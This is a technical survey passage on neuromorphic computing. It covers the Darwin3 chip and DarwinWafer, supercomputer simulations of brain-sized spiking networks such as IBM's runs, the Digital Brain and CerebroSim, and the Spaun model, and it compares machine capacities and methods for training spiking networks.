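A Darwin3 chip has a 24-by-24 grid of cores. One core manages the chip, and the others update the neurons. Users can program the neuron model, as they can on SpiNNaker and Loihi 2, but Darwin3's instructions are more specialised.

The designers noticed that most neuron models do much the same arithmetic when a computer advances them in small steps. They multiply a few stored values by constants and add the results. *Darwin3* describes a single instruction that does this for the voltage:

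$$v_{\text{new}} = p_0 v + p_1 I + p_2 a + c_0$$

Here $v$ is the voltage, $I$ is the input current, and $a$ is an adaptation variable that can make a neuron fire less readily after recent spikes. The user chooses the constants $p_0$, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $c_0$. Four bits in the instruction switch the four terms on or off.

For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the bits are 1101, which leaves out adaptation. To reproduce the neuron from the earlier worked example, whose voltage followed $0.9u + 0.15$, a programmer would set $p_0$ to 0.9 and make the input and constant add up to 0.15. Another instruction compares the voltage with the threshold, sends a spike if necessary and resets the neuron. The whole model therefore takes two instructions, apart from loading and storing values.

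The Izhikevich model, which can reproduce bursts and other firing patterns of real cells, takes five instructions. Four are enough for a basic form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a local learning rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse depending on which of its two neurons fires first. The team found that its programs were 2.2 to 28.3 times shorter than equivalent ones for SpiNNaker and Loihi 2. Models that need exponentials or division lose some of this advantage because the chip has to build those operations from simpler ones.

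The team trained a network directly on the chip to recognise handwritten digits, using rewards to adjust the timing rule. The network classified 96.0 percent correctly. The best of the five other chips in the comparison reached 97.8 percent with a method designed for its own hardware.

### Where 43 synapses per neuron comes from

The average follows from the chip's two published capacities:

$$\frac{100 \text{ million synapses}}{2.35 \text{ million neurons}} \approx 43 \text{ synapses per neuron}$$

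That is less than half of Hala Point's 111 synapses per neuron and well under one percent of the roughly 10,000 in mouse cortex. But a network on Darwin3 can have many more connections per neuron because the chip compresses its connection tables.

Each core has one table for outgoing connections and one for incoming ones. Neurons that send their spikes to the same places can share one outgoing entry. In the incoming table, listing each synapse as a target neuron's number and a weight would be simplest, but with 4,096 neurons in a core, the number takes 12 bits, more than an 8-bit weight. When a spike goes to all 4,096 neurons, the core leaves out the numbers and stores the weights in order. When several connections use the same weight, it stores that weight once.

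Shared weights save the most memory in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. A 3-by-3 filter applied at every point of a 32-by-32 image makes about 9,000 connections but has only nine weights. *Darwin3* reports that chips without such compression need 6.8 to 200 times as much memory for the weights of typical convolutional networks.

The 100 million figure is therefore probably a count of stored weights. One test supports this reading. The team put five copies of an image classifier called VGG-16 on a single chip. The standard version for such small images has roughly 15 million weights and 300 million connections, so five copies would have only 75 million weights but about 1.5 billion connections, far more than 100 million.

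The number 43 is more relevant for a model of cortex, because each real synapse has its own strength. Connections that share a weight, as in the fruit fly model on Loihi 2, also can't learn separately.

### Mazes and image classifiers

The five classifiers had about 1.05 million neurons in total, 45 percent of the chip's capacity, and voted on the content of each picture. Together they classified 93.48 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 92.98 percent for one classifier alone. Using five times as many neurons raised accuracy by only half a percentage point, so the experiment is stronger evidence of the chip's capacity than of the need for such a large network.

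A maze solver came closer to filling the chip. The team assigned one neuron to each square. Neurons for open squares excited their neighbours, and neurons for walls inhibited them. Spikes spread through the open squares, and the learning rule strengthened the synapses along their route until the team could read off the path. The largest maze had 1,534 squares on each side and needed 2,353,156 neurons, 99.9 percent of the chip's capacity. Mazes suit Darwin3 because each neuron needs to connect only to its neighbours, so 43 synapses are plenty.

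The chip solved that maze in 22 seconds using 1.8 watts. On small mazes it was slower than a program running on an Intel server processor, taking 128 milliseconds for a 63 by 63 maze while the processor took 83. The chip was slightly faster at 500 by 500, and the server program failed at 900 by 900.

The failure was due more to the program than to the processor. The team's comparison used a search method with many recursive calls, which can exhaust a computer's memory. A breadth-first search visits each square at most once and should get through a maze of 810,000 squares in well under a second. Darwin3 does use little power, but a good conventional program would probably be much faster and could use less energy as well.

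### An operating system for neurons

The Darwin team wrote an operating system, DarwinOS, and a set of programming tools that divide a network among the cores, as SpiNNTools does on SpiNNaker. Deng and colleagues describe the version for Darwin Mouse.

The compiler first adds up the neurons and synapses a network needs, and rejects the network if the machine doesn't have enough. It then divides the neurons among the cores. For regular layers, it can calculate how many neurons go in each core. For irregular networks, it fills one core at a time with neurons and their connections, moving to another core when it reaches the neuron limit or the next neuron's connections won't fit.

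Because DarwinOS can run several networks at once, it also keeps track of which neurons and synapses are in use and which parts have failed. If a network has received no spikes for a long time, the system can save it to a file and give its cores to another network that needs to run urgently. An ordinary operating system does something similar when it moves an idle program out of memory.

Placement matters because distance affects delay. Darwin Mouse has 66 modules with 12 chips each. Spikes travel directly between neighbouring chips in a module, but they have to go through an FPGA and an Ethernet network to reach another module.

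Deng and colleagues tested the whole process with a digit-recognition network of 650 neurons, far fewer than the machine's 120 million. It classified 92.8 percent of the digits correctly in their simulator but only 83 percent on Darwin Mouse. They considered this acceptable because they had left most settings at their defaults. But a loss of about ten points is a problem for anyone who wants to develop a network in software first, as TrueNorth's exact simulator allowed.

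For Darwin Monkey, the team wrote a new version that accounts for communication bandwidth and how busy each part of the machine is. It also varies the length of the time step. *DarwinSync* describes how parts of a large machine can adjust their steps to their computing load, so that a demanding step gets more time. But a simulation that has to keep pace with a robot or another real-time device can't lengthen its steps much.

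### DarwinWafer and the trouble with circuit boards

Most large neuromorphic machines connect their chips through printed circuit boards. *DarwinWafer*, a paper the team published in September 2025, argues that this approach can't scale to the size of a brain. Links across a board are several orders of magnitude worse in bandwidth, delay and energy use than links inside a chip. As a machine grows, more of its spikes must cross these links, and the energy this takes cancels most of the energy saved on the chips.

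Delays can also spoil learning. If a spike arrives so late that the receiving neuron has already fired, a timing-based rule may weaken a synapse that it should have strengthened. The machine would also be very large, since 86 billion neurons would need about 36,500 chips at 2.35 million neurons per chip.

The team solved this by mounting 64 Darwin3 chips, without their usual packages, on a silicon disc 30 centimetres across that contains the wiring between them. Unlike the builders of BrainScaleS, they could test the chips first and leave out the faulty ones. Assembly was difficult because silicon and the packaging materials expand by different amounts when heated. The finished disc warps too much to be soldered to a circuit board in the usual way, so the team pressed it against an array of spring-loaded pins. At 99.7 watts, the chips averaged 34 degrees Celsius and none exceeded 36.

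The paper reports an average of 4.9 picojoules per synaptic event and a peak of 64 trillion events a second. These figures can't both apply at 100 watts, because 64 trillion events a second at 4.9 picojoules each would take 314 watts. At 100 watts, the wafer could process about 20 trillion events a second. The paper also gives an efficiency of 0.64 trillion events per second per watt, or about 1.6 picojoules per event, but this appears to divide the peak rate by the typical power of 100 watts, so 4.9 picojoules is the safer figure.

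Bandwidth is the main reason for building the wafer, but the paper gives no measured value for it, even though the team says it saturated the central links to measure how much traffic could pass between the wafer's two halves. The paper does include simulations in which the wires carried signals cleanly at 700 megahertz. It supports its case for wafers with an argument and a working device, but offers no direct comparison because it lacks both a bandwidth measurement and a test of the same network on a circuit board.

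Spikes that leave the wafer still travel over Ethernet. By the paper's estimate, the human brain would have about a quadrillion synapses, or 10,000 for each of 100 billion neurons. About 660 wafers would have enough neurons, but storing that many separate synapses would take about 156,000 wafers.

The team also ran two brain models on the wafer:

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Chips | Share of neuron capacity | Correlation with biological wiring |
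|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two zebrafish brains | 70,000 each | 640,000 each | 1 | 6 percent | 0.896 |
| Mouse brain | 9.5 million | 500 million | 32 | 13 percent | 0.645 |

The correlation compares the connections in the simulation with those in the animal, and would be 1 if their order of strength were the same in both. *DarwinWafer* suggests that the correlation was lower for the mouse because its brain is more complex. The paper doesn't compare the model's activity with a living brain's or report how fast the simulations ran.

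The "mouse brain" also has far fewer neurons than a real one, which has 71 million. The model fits about 297,000 neurons on each chip, and at that density all 960 chips of Darwin Monkey would hold 285 million. Hala Point could hold 13 million at the density of the fruit fly model, but the networks are too different for a fair comparison of the machines.

### What Darwin Monkey has run

Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey has run a "brain-inspired" large model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to reason, write text and solve mathematical problems. The university does not give the model's size, speed, accuracy or energy use. DeepSeek's best-known models at the time had 671 billion weights, more than six times the number of synapses in the machine, so the team probably used a much smaller model.

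The university also lists simulations of the brains of a tiny worm, a zebrafish, a mouse and a macaque "at different neuron scales". Jiang (2025), in *突破性进展!国际首台,研制成功*, attributes the same list to Pan. Liu and Lu (2025), in *神经拟态类脑计算机“悟空”问世*, write more cautiously that the machine could "preliminarily" simulate these animals' brains. The zebrafish and mouse simulations may be the ones reported in the wafer paper. Nobody seems to have published the macaque simulation's neuron count, its wiring or a comparison with a real macaque.

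It isn't clear how much of the machine uses the new wafers either. Each of the 15 servers has 64 chips, the same number as a DarwinWafer, and the university presents a wafer-based server in the same announcement, but it doesn't say whether all 15 are built that way.

Work published in 2026 has been on a smaller scale. In May, *Frequency Matching in Spiking Neural Networks for mmWave Sensing* (2026) used a Darwin3 board to run only the final, spiking part of a network that interprets radar signals. The reported time covers only that part, so it doesn't show how long Darwin3 would take to do the whole task. *SNNL* (2026) presented a programming framework for neuromorphic hardware and discussed Darwin3 alongside SpiNNaker and Loihi. By late 2026, there still seemed to be no published benchmark of a network running across all 960 chips.

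## Brain-sized networks on general-purpose hardware

Supercomputers have run spiking networks far larger than any published on a neuromorphic machine. Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons in 2005 and IBM simulated 530 billion in 2012, both more than the 86 billion in a human brain. Two Chinese groups have since run models based on brain scans, each with 86 billion neurons. These networks produced brain-like rhythms and patterns of activity but could do very little, whereas Spaun, a model with only 2.5 million neurons, could read digits, remember lists and write down answers.

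### A hundred billion neurons on 27 processors

Izhikevich, a neuroscientist known for a simple model of the spiking neuron, finished the first of these runs on 27 October 2005. The announcement, reposted as *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, describes a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres square and parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. The network had almost a quadrillion synapses, or about 10,000 per neuron. One simulated second took 50 days on 27 processors, which is 4.3 million times slower than real time.

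At 4 bytes each, the weights would have filled 4,000 terabytes, far more than a small cluster could store. Izhikevich's program therefore recalculated the connections at every step instead of storing them. This was possible because the wiring followed fixed rules and never changed. *Large brain simulations* notes that the human-sized version had the same anatomy as a smaller model but left out its ability to learn.

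The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings of real brains, and clusters of neurons that switched between active and quiet states. It had no task, but the run still shows that neuron counts can be misleading, because a very small computer can simulate almost any number of neurons given enough time.

### IBM's cat-scale simulation

In November 2009 IBM announced a SyNAPSE-funded simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses (Modha, 2009, *Archives for 2009*). It ran on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, or about 17 bytes per synapse. Modha's summary gives its speed as 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, but the same page also gives a figure of 83 times slower.

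Each neuron was a single point with a simple rule for firing, and the synapses could change strength as the network ran. The wiring followed statistics from a study of cat cortex. The team stimulated the network with a pattern in the shape of the IBM logo. The network did not learn to recognise the logo, but activity spread through its layers much as it does in experiments on real brains. The network also alternated between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does.

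"Cat-scale" referred only to the number of neurons and synapses, and Modha wrote that the simulation "does not chase the rat". By the modern count, a cat's cortex has about 250 million neurons, and the simulation had more than six times as many.

Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne and later founded the Human Brain Project, wrote IBM a furious letter about its cat brain simulation. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation as "Shameful and Unethical" Hoax* (2009) quotes him calling the work a "hoax and a PR stunt" and suggesting that it fell short of an ant's intelligence. He objected that the neurons had no branches and no detailed ion channels, the pores that produce a real cell's electrical signals. He also claimed that anyone with a big enough computer could do the same with existing programs such as NEST.

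Markram was right that Modha's model was not a cat's brain, but Modha hadn't said it was. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), Modha kept correcting journalists who left out the word "scale". More detailed neurons would not have made the model a cat's brain either. In *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (2010), the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski compared Modha's and Markram's projects and found that both produced activity that resembled sleep or epilepsy more than cat behavior. Both models lacked senses, muscles and essential brain structures such as the cerebellum. Sejnowski thought it was still unclear how much brain function is lost when neurons are simplified, and suggested that Modha and Markram compare their models directly.

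Markram was less fair about the computing. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student working with IBM's competitors in SyNAPSE, told IEEE Spectrum that other simulation programs probably couldn't handle a machine of that size. He was also impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3 percent between processor cores. In 2013, four years after IBM's simulation, a Japanese and German team used NEST, one of the programs Markram named, to simulate a slightly larger network. It had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses and ran on 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer. Each simulated second took 40 minutes, 2,400 times slower than real time.

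Markram's own approach did not produce a whole brain. In a 2009 lecture, he promised a simulated human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. The Blue Brain Project announced in its *News and Press Releases* (2024) that it would close at the end of 2024. Its late releases included very detailed models of parts of a rat's cortex and hippocampus.

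### Why IBM needed 530 billion neurons

In 2012, IBM simulated the hardware of TrueNorth, which was still in development. *10¹⁴* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reports a simulation of 2.084 billion TrueNorth cores with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. The simulation used nearly 1.6 million processor cores of the Sequoia supercomputer and ran 1,542 times slower than real time. Each test covered half a simulated second and took about 13 minutes.

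The neuron count is so large because TrueNorth's design gives each neuron only 256 synapses. The team wanted to match the 100 trillion synapses of the SyNAPSE vision, which takes about 390 billion neurons at that ratio. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, 10 billion neurons would have been enough. The network therefore had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but roughly the same number of synapses as low estimates for the brain.

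In a post with the same title, Modha (2012) describes a network of 77 regions, with random wiring inside each region and long-distance wiring modelled on a macaque's. The network had no task. The team adjusted its activity to a "self-critical" state, in which activity neither dies out nor grows out of control. Both the report and the post state that the network was not a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

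### Human-sized models from brain scans

The Digital Brain, from Fudan University in Shanghai, is based on scans of the brain of Jianfeng Feng, who led the work. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) divided the scans into about 24,000 small blocks called voxels and gave each voxel a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They then used a second type of scan, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, to estimate how strongly the voxels connect. The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. A journal published the work in December 2024.

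The largest version has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and runs on 14,012 GPUs. Simulating one second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. This is much faster than IBM's run, but the model leaves out the time signals take to travel between neurons, and it doesn't learn.

The synapse count may also be twice the number of connections. Lu and colleagues give neurons in the cerebellum an average of 100 inputs and all others 1,000, which comes to 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the published total. Their synapses have fast and slow receptors, so they may have counted each connection once for each receptor type. Either way, most of the model's neurons are in the cerebellum and have very few synapses.

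To make the model behave like Feng's brain at rest, the researchers adjusted the strength of its synapses until its simulated blood-oxygen signals followed those from the scanner. The average correlation reached 0.93. This measures fit rather than prediction, because the program tuned the model to the same signals used in the comparison. The researchers fitted a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then generated the larger network from the same statistics. The two networks' signals were highly consistent, so the other 85.8 billion neurons added little for this purpose.

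The researchers also tested the Digital Brain on a visual task. A volunteer, one of the researchers, looked at 30 pictures in a scanner and rated how pleasant each one was. The researchers estimated what input would reproduce the volunteer's activity in one visual area and injected it into the model, which never received the pictures themselves. The signals then spread through the model. Across the whole brain, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.53. A separate statistical formula, trained on the volunteer's real brain activity, converted the model's activity into ratings, which had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones. This is decent evidence that the large-scale wiring carries signals to roughly the right places, but it doesn't show that the model can see or judge a picture.

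A group at Sun Yat-sen University simulated more synapses. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million cores of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They built the wiring from scans in much the same way as the Fudan group, but included delays.

Those delays help with a basic problem of running spiking networks on ordinary supercomputers. The average message in the simulation was 357 bytes, while the network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Feng and colleagues combined messages going the same way and passed them on through intermediate processors. A typical spike wasn't due for about 76 time steps, so the program could send it early while the processors worked on something else. The whole program ran 59 to 262 percent faster than with a standard method in which every process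 receives all the spikes and discards those it doesn't need.

They dealt with memory much as Izhikevich had. The program can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a random-number seed whenever the neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent of the original. Regenerating synapses works only if they never change, so a network that does this can't learn.

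The main stage of the full run took roughly 50 minutes. Feng and colleagues measured its speed in arithmetic operations and computing time but did not compare it with biological time, so there is no published figure for how much slower than real time it ran. In 2009 Modha predicted that a human-scale simulation in near real time might become possible in 2019, on a computer with 4 petabytes of memory that could do a quintillion operations a second. LineShine exceeds both figures, but nobody seems to have reported a human-scale simulation in near real time.

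A European group prefers to store every synapse. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) point out that the Digital Brain doesn't hold information about individual synapses. Their largest run used a GPU version of NEST to simulate a random network of about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs, with 225,000 neurons per GPU. They estimate that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. To make such estimates, they had a few GPUs build their share of a much larger network without running it.

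The same program ran a model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 GPUs from 2017. The simulation was about 15 times slower than real time.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1 quadrillion | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| IBM cat-scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 147,456 processors | 83 to 1,000 |
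| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1.6 million cores | 1,542 |
| NEST on the K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Digital Brain, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| NEST on GPUs, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 1,024 GPUs | Not given |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 11.2 million cores | Not given |

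A computer can simulate far fewer neurons when they are more realistic. Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute in Seattle, describes a 2025 simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with cells and connections based on the institute's data. According to Feng and colleagues, it had 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 computers, or about 62 neurons per computer. CerebroSim had 4.7 million neurons per computer. LineShine's computers are each much more powerful than Fugaku's, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

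### What statistical wiring leaves out

These models have as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody has mapped which neurons connect to which in a human brain. Builders instead give the program a probability that a neuron in one group connects to a neuron in another, and the program uses these probabilities to pick the pairs at random.

The Digital Brain's scans provide very little information compared with the size of the network. There are about 570 million possible directed links between its 24,000 voxels, and about 4 million of them (0.72 percent) have a value above zero. The program used those 4 million values and some general facts about cortical layers to lay out 47.8 trillion synapses, more than 10 million for every measured link.

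If the program started from a different random seed, nearly all the individual connections would change, but the network would still have the same average firing rates and rhythms. Statistical wiring is therefore reasonable for studying rhythms but poor for reproducing a skill or a memory. These depend on particular connections having particular strengths, so two people's brains could have similar statistics even if only one of them could play the piano.

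The fruit fly brain, which Sandia's group simulated on Loihi 2, is a good comparison because scientists have mapped its wiring. In 2009 IEEE Spectrum used a fly reacting to sugar water as an example of something nobody could simulate. Philip Shiu and colleagues later used the map to build a leaky integrate-and-fire model of the whole brain, as *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The model's neurons were as crude as those in the human-sized models, so the accurate wiring probably explains the correct predictions.

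A randomly wired network could in principle learn useful connections, as ordinary artificial neural networks do. IBM's 2009 network had synapses that could change. But it ran 100 times slower than real time, so one day of experience would have taken more than three months, and it had no body or senses to get experience from. The Digital Brain and CerebroSim have fixed synapses. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought the biological evidence was too weak to set learning rules for a whole brain.

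Networks of this size are also hard to adjust from outside. *Mechanistic bridges* points out that large spiking models are poorly suited to repeated runs with different settings or to fitting an individual person. CerebroSim is meant to help researchers study brain disorders, and Feng and colleagues compared a normal version with an epileptic one. They plotted 5,638 neurons from each and described the epileptic firing as more irregular and clustered. Studying epilepsy is a plausible use for statistical wiring, since the disorder affects the activity of whole neuron populations, but they would need to compare the model with recordings from patients.

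### Spaun: 2.5 million neurons with jobs to do

Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada took the opposite approach with Spaun, a brain model published in 2012. They decided what each part of the model should do, then calculated the connections that would make it do that. Spaun has 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, about 1/34,000 of the number in the human-sized models. It takes images of 28 by 28 pixels as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm.

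The method treats the activity of a group of neurons as a code for a number or a list of numbers. Suppose that a group represents the value $x$, and that neuron $i$ fires at a rate $a_i(x)$. To make the next group represent some function $f(x)$, such as the square of $x$, the designers find a set of constants $d_i$ for which

$$\sum_i a_i(x)\,d_i \approx f(x)$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points. The synaptic weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is then $w_{ji} = e_j d_i$, where $e_j$ determines how strongly and in which direction neuron $j$ responds to the value. The designers repeated this for every connection between groups, so each step of a task became a pattern of synaptic weights.

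Spaun could do eight tasks without changes to the model between them. It copied handwritten digits, recognised them, counted, recalled lists, answered questions about a list, and learned by trial and error which of several choices brought the most reward. It could also find the rule behind a series of examples and apply it to a new one, as in some intelligence tests. An instruction in the image stream specified the task, and a part of the model based on the basal ganglia directed information between the other parts.

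To remember a list, Spaun combined the code for each digit with a code for its position and added the results. It recalled the first and last digits better than those in the middle, as people usually do. This is a more demanding comparison with biology than matching a rhythm, because it tests whether the model fails in the same way as a person.

Spaun was slow, needing hours of computing for each simulated second, and its abilities were narrow. It could learn which choice brought the most reward, but it couldn't learn a completely new kind of task, because people had designed its parts for eight specific tasks. Much of its intelligence was arguably in that design, which the larger networks lacked and could not have gained just by adding neurons.

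### DeepSouth and its 228 trillion operations a second

Western Sydney University planned a machine called DeepSouth to run networks the size of a human brain at high speed on FPGAs, the rewirable chips that CAM-Brain also used. The university's *World first supercomputer capable of brain-scale simulation being built* announced it in December 2023. The university advertised 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, which it said rivalled the estimated rate in a human brain. The Decoder's *DeepSouth supercomputer to simulate neural networks on a brain scale from 2024* reports that the FPGAs were standard products and that the machine could be expanded by adding more of them.

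No practical number of FPGAs could hold 86 billion separate neuron circuits, so a machine like this has to use time-multiplexing, as TrueNorth's cores did. Designers can arrange each shared circuit like an assembly line, to start updating a new neuron on every clock tick. At 200 megahertz, a typical speed for an FPGA, one such circuit could update 200,000 neurons every millisecond, and 430,000 circuits could update 86 billion.

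Storing the connections is harder. André van Schaik, who directs the university's neuromorphic centre, had already worked on this problem, and in 2018 he and two colleagues reported simulating between 20 million and 2.6 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in real time on a single FPGA. They grouped the neurons into columns like those in cortex and stored the connections by group, so that all the connections fit on the chip. The upper figure is well over a billion neurons, six years before Hala Point. As with the human-sized supercomputer models, this was possible only because the neurons didn't each have their own list of connections.

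The advertised speed is modest for 86 billion neurons, since each would get only about 2,650 synaptic operations a second. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, every neuron could fire about 2.7 times a second in real time, but with 10,000 it could fire only about once every four seconds. Intel's Hala Point has a higher peak rate, 380 trillion synaptic operations a second, though Intel doesn't present it as a human-sized machine. The university's claim to be first also needs qualifying, because IBM had simulated a larger network in 2012, though far more slowly than real time.

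The machine was due to operate by April 2024, according to iTnews' *Western Sydney University to build supercomputer*. Data Center Dynamics' *Western Sydney University to get DeepSouth neuromorphic supercomputer in 2024* reported that the university had released few details of the hardware. It is unclear whether the university completed DeepSouth as planned, or whether it ran a network the size of a human brain on it.

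## What limits the use of very large neuron machines

Hala Point, Darwin Monkey and the SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden each have room for more than a billion neurons, but nobody seems to have published a network that comes close to filling any of them. The table compares the main machines, with a dash for each missing figure.

| Machine | Neuron target | Neurons it can hold | Synapses per neuron | Power | Speed (real time = 1) | Largest network reported |
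|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM-Brain Machine | 1 billion by 2001 | 75 million, 1999 | At most 27 on average | – | Under 150 ticks a second when full | One module, up to 1,152 neurons |
| Neurogrid | – | 1 million, 2009 | About 5,000, shared | A few watts | 1 | 1 million |
| BrainScaleS | – | 3.9 million, 2017 | 220 | Up to 2 kW per wafer | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| SpiNNaker | 1 billion, from 2006 | 0.9 billion at 1,000 per core, 2018 | 1,000 assumed | About 58 kW | 1 | 77,000, and a larger cortex model with no published count |
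| TrueNorth | 10 billion, no date | 134 million, 2015 | 256 | 0.07 W per chip | 1 | Up to 8 million, on 8 chips |
| Hala Point | Over 1 billion, from 2020 | 1.15 billion, 2024 | 111 | Up to 2.6 kW | Up to 20 | 30 million with random input |
| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | 5 billion, due 2024 | 5.3 billion at 1,000 per core, 2025 | Up to 3,300 | – | 1 | 7,859, on one chip |
| Darwin Monkey | – | 2.26 billion, 2025 | 44 | 2 kW | – | 9.5 million, on half a wafer |

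The power figure for SpiNNaker is an estimate. Twelve of its 1,200 boards drew about 580 watts while running a cortex model in 2019.

Most of these machines have far fewer synapses per neuron than cortex, which has 1,000 to 10,000. Neurogrid has thousands per neuron because neighbouring neurons share synapses. Most machines have also run only networks much smaller than their capacity. Neurogrid, the smallest machine in the table, is the exception.

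A machine can be useful without running one huge network, as in Leipzig's drug screening. But its neuron count then measures how much separate work it can do, rather than the size of a brain.

### Memory for synapses

The SpiNNaker2 chip can hold a large number of neurons, but that leaves very little memory for their connections. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) gives its capacity as more than 150,000 neurons, or about 1,024 on each of 152 cores. Each core has 128 kilobytes of memory for its program, neurons and synapses. That is 128 bytes per neuron, so even with one-byte weights a neuron must have fewer than 128 separate synapses.

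The chip also connects to gigabytes of external memory, but the software for spiking networks can't use it yet. When it can, the speed of the chip's two memory links may become the next limit. They carry at most 6.4 gigabytes a second, enough to fetch 1.6 billion synapses of 4 bytes each, while the chip can process over 1.8 billion synaptic events a second from its internal memory.

Each core needs its own copy of the weights it uses, which limits how much memory sharing weights can save. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) presents a simulator that estimates the time and energy a spiking network would need on many chips. One test case was an image classifier with 55 million weights, built as a spiking version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Its neurons and weights would fit on 32 Loihi 2 chips if every weight were stored once, but the copies raise the number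 to 506. The power these chips draw whether or not they have work to do accounts for half of the estimated energy per image.

### Traffic between chips

In the same simulation, communication determined the speed. The busiest core needed 20 microseconds for each time step, but the busiest link needed 94, so even the busiest core would be idle almost 80 percent of the time. Sending the messages, however, took only 3 percent of the energy.

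These figures are estimates, and Oh and Lee took no measurements of their own from real chips. For the first Loihi chip, their simulator's energy estimates were within 0.25 percent of those from a more detailed simulator. For Loihi 2, they had to infer the energy per event from a published test. The resulting estimates agreed well with a second test but were 11 to 22 times too low for a third, which used a network that removes noise from sound. The estimates are probably more reliable for finding bottlenecks than for predicting total energy use.

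### Placing a network on a machine

Even a machine with enough synapses may not have them where a network needs them. Vogginger and Mayr (2026) tested this in *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* using random networks, in which every pair of neurons has the same chance of being connected. A network of 10,000 neurons with a 1 percent chance of connection has about a million synapses, and the wafer has about 44 million. The placement software still left out more than 10 percent of the network's synapses.

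The wiring inside each chip caused the loss of synapses. Switches connect the wires that carry spikes to blocks of synapses, but the designers included only one in eight of the possible switches. A wire can therefore reach a chip that has free synapses but be unable to connect to them. When Vogginger and Mayr ignored this restriction in their calculations, networks of up to 13,216 neurons lost almost no synapses.

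Denser networks did worse. With a 5 percent chance of connection, losses began at about 4,000 neurons and passed 25 percent at 10,000. These results come from the first version of the placement software, and Vogginger and Mayr expect the newer version to do better. More switches would also help but might weaken the signals.

Placement also matters on digital machines. Oh and Lee rearranged the 55-million-weight transformer on its simulated chips, which reduced the product of its energy use and running time by up to 38 percent.

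### How researchers train spiking networks

A machine with a billion neurons needs suitable weights before it can do anything useful. Conventional training works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This is difficult with spiking neurons because a neuron whose voltage is below the threshold usually stays below it after a small change in a weight. The output then stays the same, so the calculation can't show how to adjust the weight.

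The surrogate gradient method gets around this by pretending that the spike is smooth, but only when calculating the corrections. The network still runs with real spikes. One common choice for the slope is

$$\frac{ds}{du} \approx \frac{1}{(1 + k\,|u - \theta|)^2}$$

where $s$ is the spike (0 or 1), $u$ the voltage, $\theta$ the threshold and $k$ a constant that sets how quickly the slope falls away. With $\theta = 1$ and $k = 10$, a neuron at 0.9 has a slope of 0.25, while one at 0.2 has a slope of about 0.01. Neurons that nearly fired therefore get much larger corrections. The method works well, but the computer has to remember every neuron's voltage at every time step, and most researchers do this training on GPUs.

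Another method is to train a conventional network and convert it to a spiking one, turning each artificial neuron's output into a firing rate. Suppose the output is 0.37 and the spiking neuron adds 0.37 to its voltage at each step, firing and subtracting 1 whenever the voltage reaches 1. In 10 steps it fires three times, a rate of 0.3. In 100 steps it fires 37 times, a rate of exactly 0.37. Conversion is easy to apply to existing networks, but greater precision takes more time and more spikes, which was also LeCun's objection to TrueNorth.

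Local learning rules, like those on Loihi and Darwin3, let a chip learn while it runs, without storing the network's history. But these rules give a synapse deep inside a network no information about whether it helped or harmed the final answer.

A network may behave differently on the chip than in the training software, whichever method researchers use. In most training software a spike reaches the next layer within the same time step, but on Loihi it arrives one step later. The rule for resetting a neuron may also differ. For a network that recognises gestures, Oh and Lee found that using the training software's firing rates raised the estimated energy by 74 to 80 percent. For one of the spiking transformers, the difference was 2 percent.

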